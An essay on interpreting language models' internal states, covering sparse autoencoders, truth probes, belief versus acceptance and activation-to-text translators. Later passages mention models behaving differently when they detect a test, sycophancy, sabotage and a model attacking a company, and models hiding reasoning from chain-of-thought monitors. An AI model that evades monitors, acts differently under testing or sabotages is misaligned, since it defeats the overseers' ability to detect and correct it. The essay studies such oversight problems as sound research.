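A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to redescribe a model's activations using a huge number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers don't have to choose beforehand which facts to look for. The largest one Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024, had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers objects that such units mostly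 represent concepts, not propositions. Some may not even represent concepts. One unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

Chains of thought already consist of sentences and often mention goals, but they can leave out or misreport what produced an answer. Credences are difficult too, since the probability a language model gives each possible next word isn't its credence in a claim. It might give "Paris" a probability of only 0.7 after "The capital of France is" because the sentence could also continue with "the city of Paris".

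### Reading a belief with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one kind of information in a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents statements as true or false, they might give it many statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They record the activations at one layer, label each record true or false, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.

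The simplest probes multiply each activation by a number and add up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the probe multiplied the first by 1 and the second by −2. A statement that produced activations of 4 and 1 would score 4 − 2 = 2, and one that produced 3 and 2 would score 3 − 4 = −1. If the probe treated statements with positive scores as true and the rest as false, it would classify the first statement as true and the second as false.

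Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes of the model's activations could then identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations so that a black piece read as white, the model made moves that suited the altered board.

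Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four requirements that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises them roughly as follows.

| Requirement | What it demands | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks what is true | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Such states fit together logically | They mark a statement and its negation as true |
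| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject | It works for geography but not for chemistry |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Changing the state makes no difference to what the model does |

Accuracy and uniformity test whether the probe can predict which statements are true, not whether it can predict what the model will do. Accuracy also resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since the model counts as having beliefs only if most of them are true. Coherence is a form of structural rationality.

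Whether a model uses the information in its activations matters for explaining its output, because activations can carry information that plays no part in producing that output, just as the woman's wish to see her brother played no part in her setting off. To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. When they erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural, models became worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers can also restore some of a model's activations while changing others, which lets them hold part of the process as it actually was, an advantage they don't have when studying a person.

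Probes for truth have had trouble with coherence. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested some probes on negations of the statements they were trained on, the probes did worse than chance. They may have learned to detect something like a simple, positive sentence from Wikipedia. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a possible explanation from later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two patterns in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other also depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

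Suppose the general pattern adds 1 to a probe's score for a true statement and subtracts 1 for a false one. The other pattern adds 2 for a true statement and subtracts 2 for a false one, but does the reverse if the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on statements without "not" could rely on both patterns, scoring true statements 3 and false ones −3. It would then get every statement containing "not" wrong, because a true one would score 1 − 2 = −1 and a false one −1 + 2 = 1.

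### Does behaviour have to come first?

Friedman and Duede think that findings like these are too fragile to show what a model believes, unless we ground them in how it behaves across many situations. They worry, for example, that researchers find the concepts they look for. Experts believe most of the true statements in a typical dataset, so a probe for truth might be detecting expert opinion instead. We could separate the two with statements that experts are wrong about, but the people labeling them will seldom know which those are.

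They also doubt that current probes can tell belief from acceptance. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they take accepting a claim to mean treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A climber who thinks her rope is probably fine might still accept that it is damaged and replace it, but she wouldn't bother if she only needed it to tie up a parcel. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should depend only on the evidence. An internal state could meet all four requirements and still be acceptance. To find out which it is, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what the system does.

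Internal evidence about intentions can be just as ambiguous. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, one of its internal states may represent "hat" as the final word before the model reaches it, while the possibility of ending on "cat" also affects how it writes the line. This might mean that the model hasn't committed itself to "hat", as someone with a real intention would. Friedman and Duede suggest that the model may instead be carrying out one plan in a way that leaves a second one open, as people often do.

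Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and each adjusts its field when another fish's signal interferes. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only by watching fish hunt that such signals mostly resemble communication, and that prey produces much more localised ones. When they tried localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models the same way, by varying their instructions, tools and earlier conversation before deciding what to look for inside.

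A defender of internal methods can accept much of this and still reply that probes and behavioural experiments work well together. We could run a probe repeatedly while changing only the stakes, and if the reading changed too, that would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research task, but that makes the test difficult but still possible. Behavioural evidence also has limits, since a model might act differently when it detects a test.

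Looking inside a model can also help explain its mistakes. Millière and Buckner imagine a model that follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Its behaviour alone would show only that it chose the wrong verb, but a probe might show that it had represented the subject as plural. If researchers then change that representation to singular and the model chooses the right verb, they have evidence that it made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject.

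Friedman and Duede are right that we need behaviour to work out what an internal state does, and the test for use already relies on it. But internal evidence can sometimes separate interpretations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose a program at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change whenever the sum is hard. We would have good reason to think it was cheating if we found that it worked out the right amount and then subtracted two cents, but not if we found a mistake in its arithmetic. Internal evidence can't rule out the swapped interpretation on which Karl believes in a void, because the same things happen in his brain on both interpretations.

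### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Some people think a language model has no attitudes inside it to find. One such view is that language models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend this view and then raise a problem for it. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it comes from a word that somebody wrote about him. They argue that even a language model's new sentences can get their meaning from human writing in a similar way.

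New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular person. The user who asked for the name could have supplied that intention, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a program had randomly generated the request. They conclude that we must change our theory of names, deny that this one refers to anyone, or accept that the model has intentions.

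They take this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue instead that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so the models' outputs are meaningless. The example of Marion Starlight doesn't settle the disagreement, because one side starts from the meaning of the name and the other from the models' lack of intentions.

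Lederman and Mahowald also say that interpretationists have independent reasons to credit language models with beliefs. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and you credit it with ordinary beliefs about professors, you can easily predict that it will describe Lu as someone who reads French. You couldn't easily predict this from its weights. They count an explanation as good if it makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. These are all standards for prediction, so their test is very close to the predictive criterion. Better tools for looking inside a model are therefore unlikely to count against its having beliefs, because a detailed account of its internal workings would still be harder to use than one based on beliefs.

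Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, arguing that language models represent the world but leaving open whether their dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Coding agents can follow a plan through many steps and revise it when something fails. However, a user sets their goals, they often remember nothing from one session to the next, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. Internal evidence could help test this second suggestion, and Goldstein and Levinstein expect such evidence to be especially useful to representationalists.

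In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets the dispute aside by talking about quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would attribute that belief to it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that the definition captures what belief really is. A programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without first deciding whether it has a mind. Even Block's machine could have quasi-beliefs. But the term doesn't help us choose between conflicting interpretations, because we still have to say whether an appropriate scheme must explain behaviour as well as predict it.

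### Putting internal activity into words

By late 2026, researchers had tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for training Claude to translate activations into text. An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into another form, in this case text, and then rebuild the input from it. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

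Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic has found what it calls a mental workspace in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

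Over the past year, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has turned from mainly seeking a full account of how neural networks work to research it expects to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey says that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as models put less of their reasoning into words.

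A monitor mainly has to predict what a model will do, so a phrase in the translation that usually comes shortly before sabotage is a useful warning even if it misdescribes what is going on in the model. But someone investigating why a model attacked a company needs the description to be true.

Rebuilding the activations from the text is a good way to check that the translation hasn't lost information, but it doesn't prove that the translation is right. If the network can rebuild them from "Lo, a rabbit", it could presumably learn to rebuild them from "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Goals raise a similar problem. Suppose researchers find that a system gives every option a number and always picks the option with the highest number. They could record the number as how much the system wants that option. But as with the boy at the lemonade stand, they could also record it as how much the system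 wants to avoid that option, and both descriptions would fit the same computation.

They can rule out the second description only by assuming that the system generally acts in ways it believes will get it what it wants. Chalmers regards this as part of having beliefs and desires. So a translation does need some charity, but only enough to assume structural rationality.

Stronger principles of charity could do harm here. A translator that learned from human writing may tend to describe a model's states in whatever way would make sense of a person in the same position. This would amount to following something like Grandy's principle of humanity, even if nobody intended it. Chalmers questions researchers' reliance on Claude to interpret the units in Claude's own autoencoder. Suppose two translations fit the activations equally well, but one gives the model a good reason for what it did and the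 other gives it a bad one. A translator that always chose the good reason would be poor at detecting bad motives.
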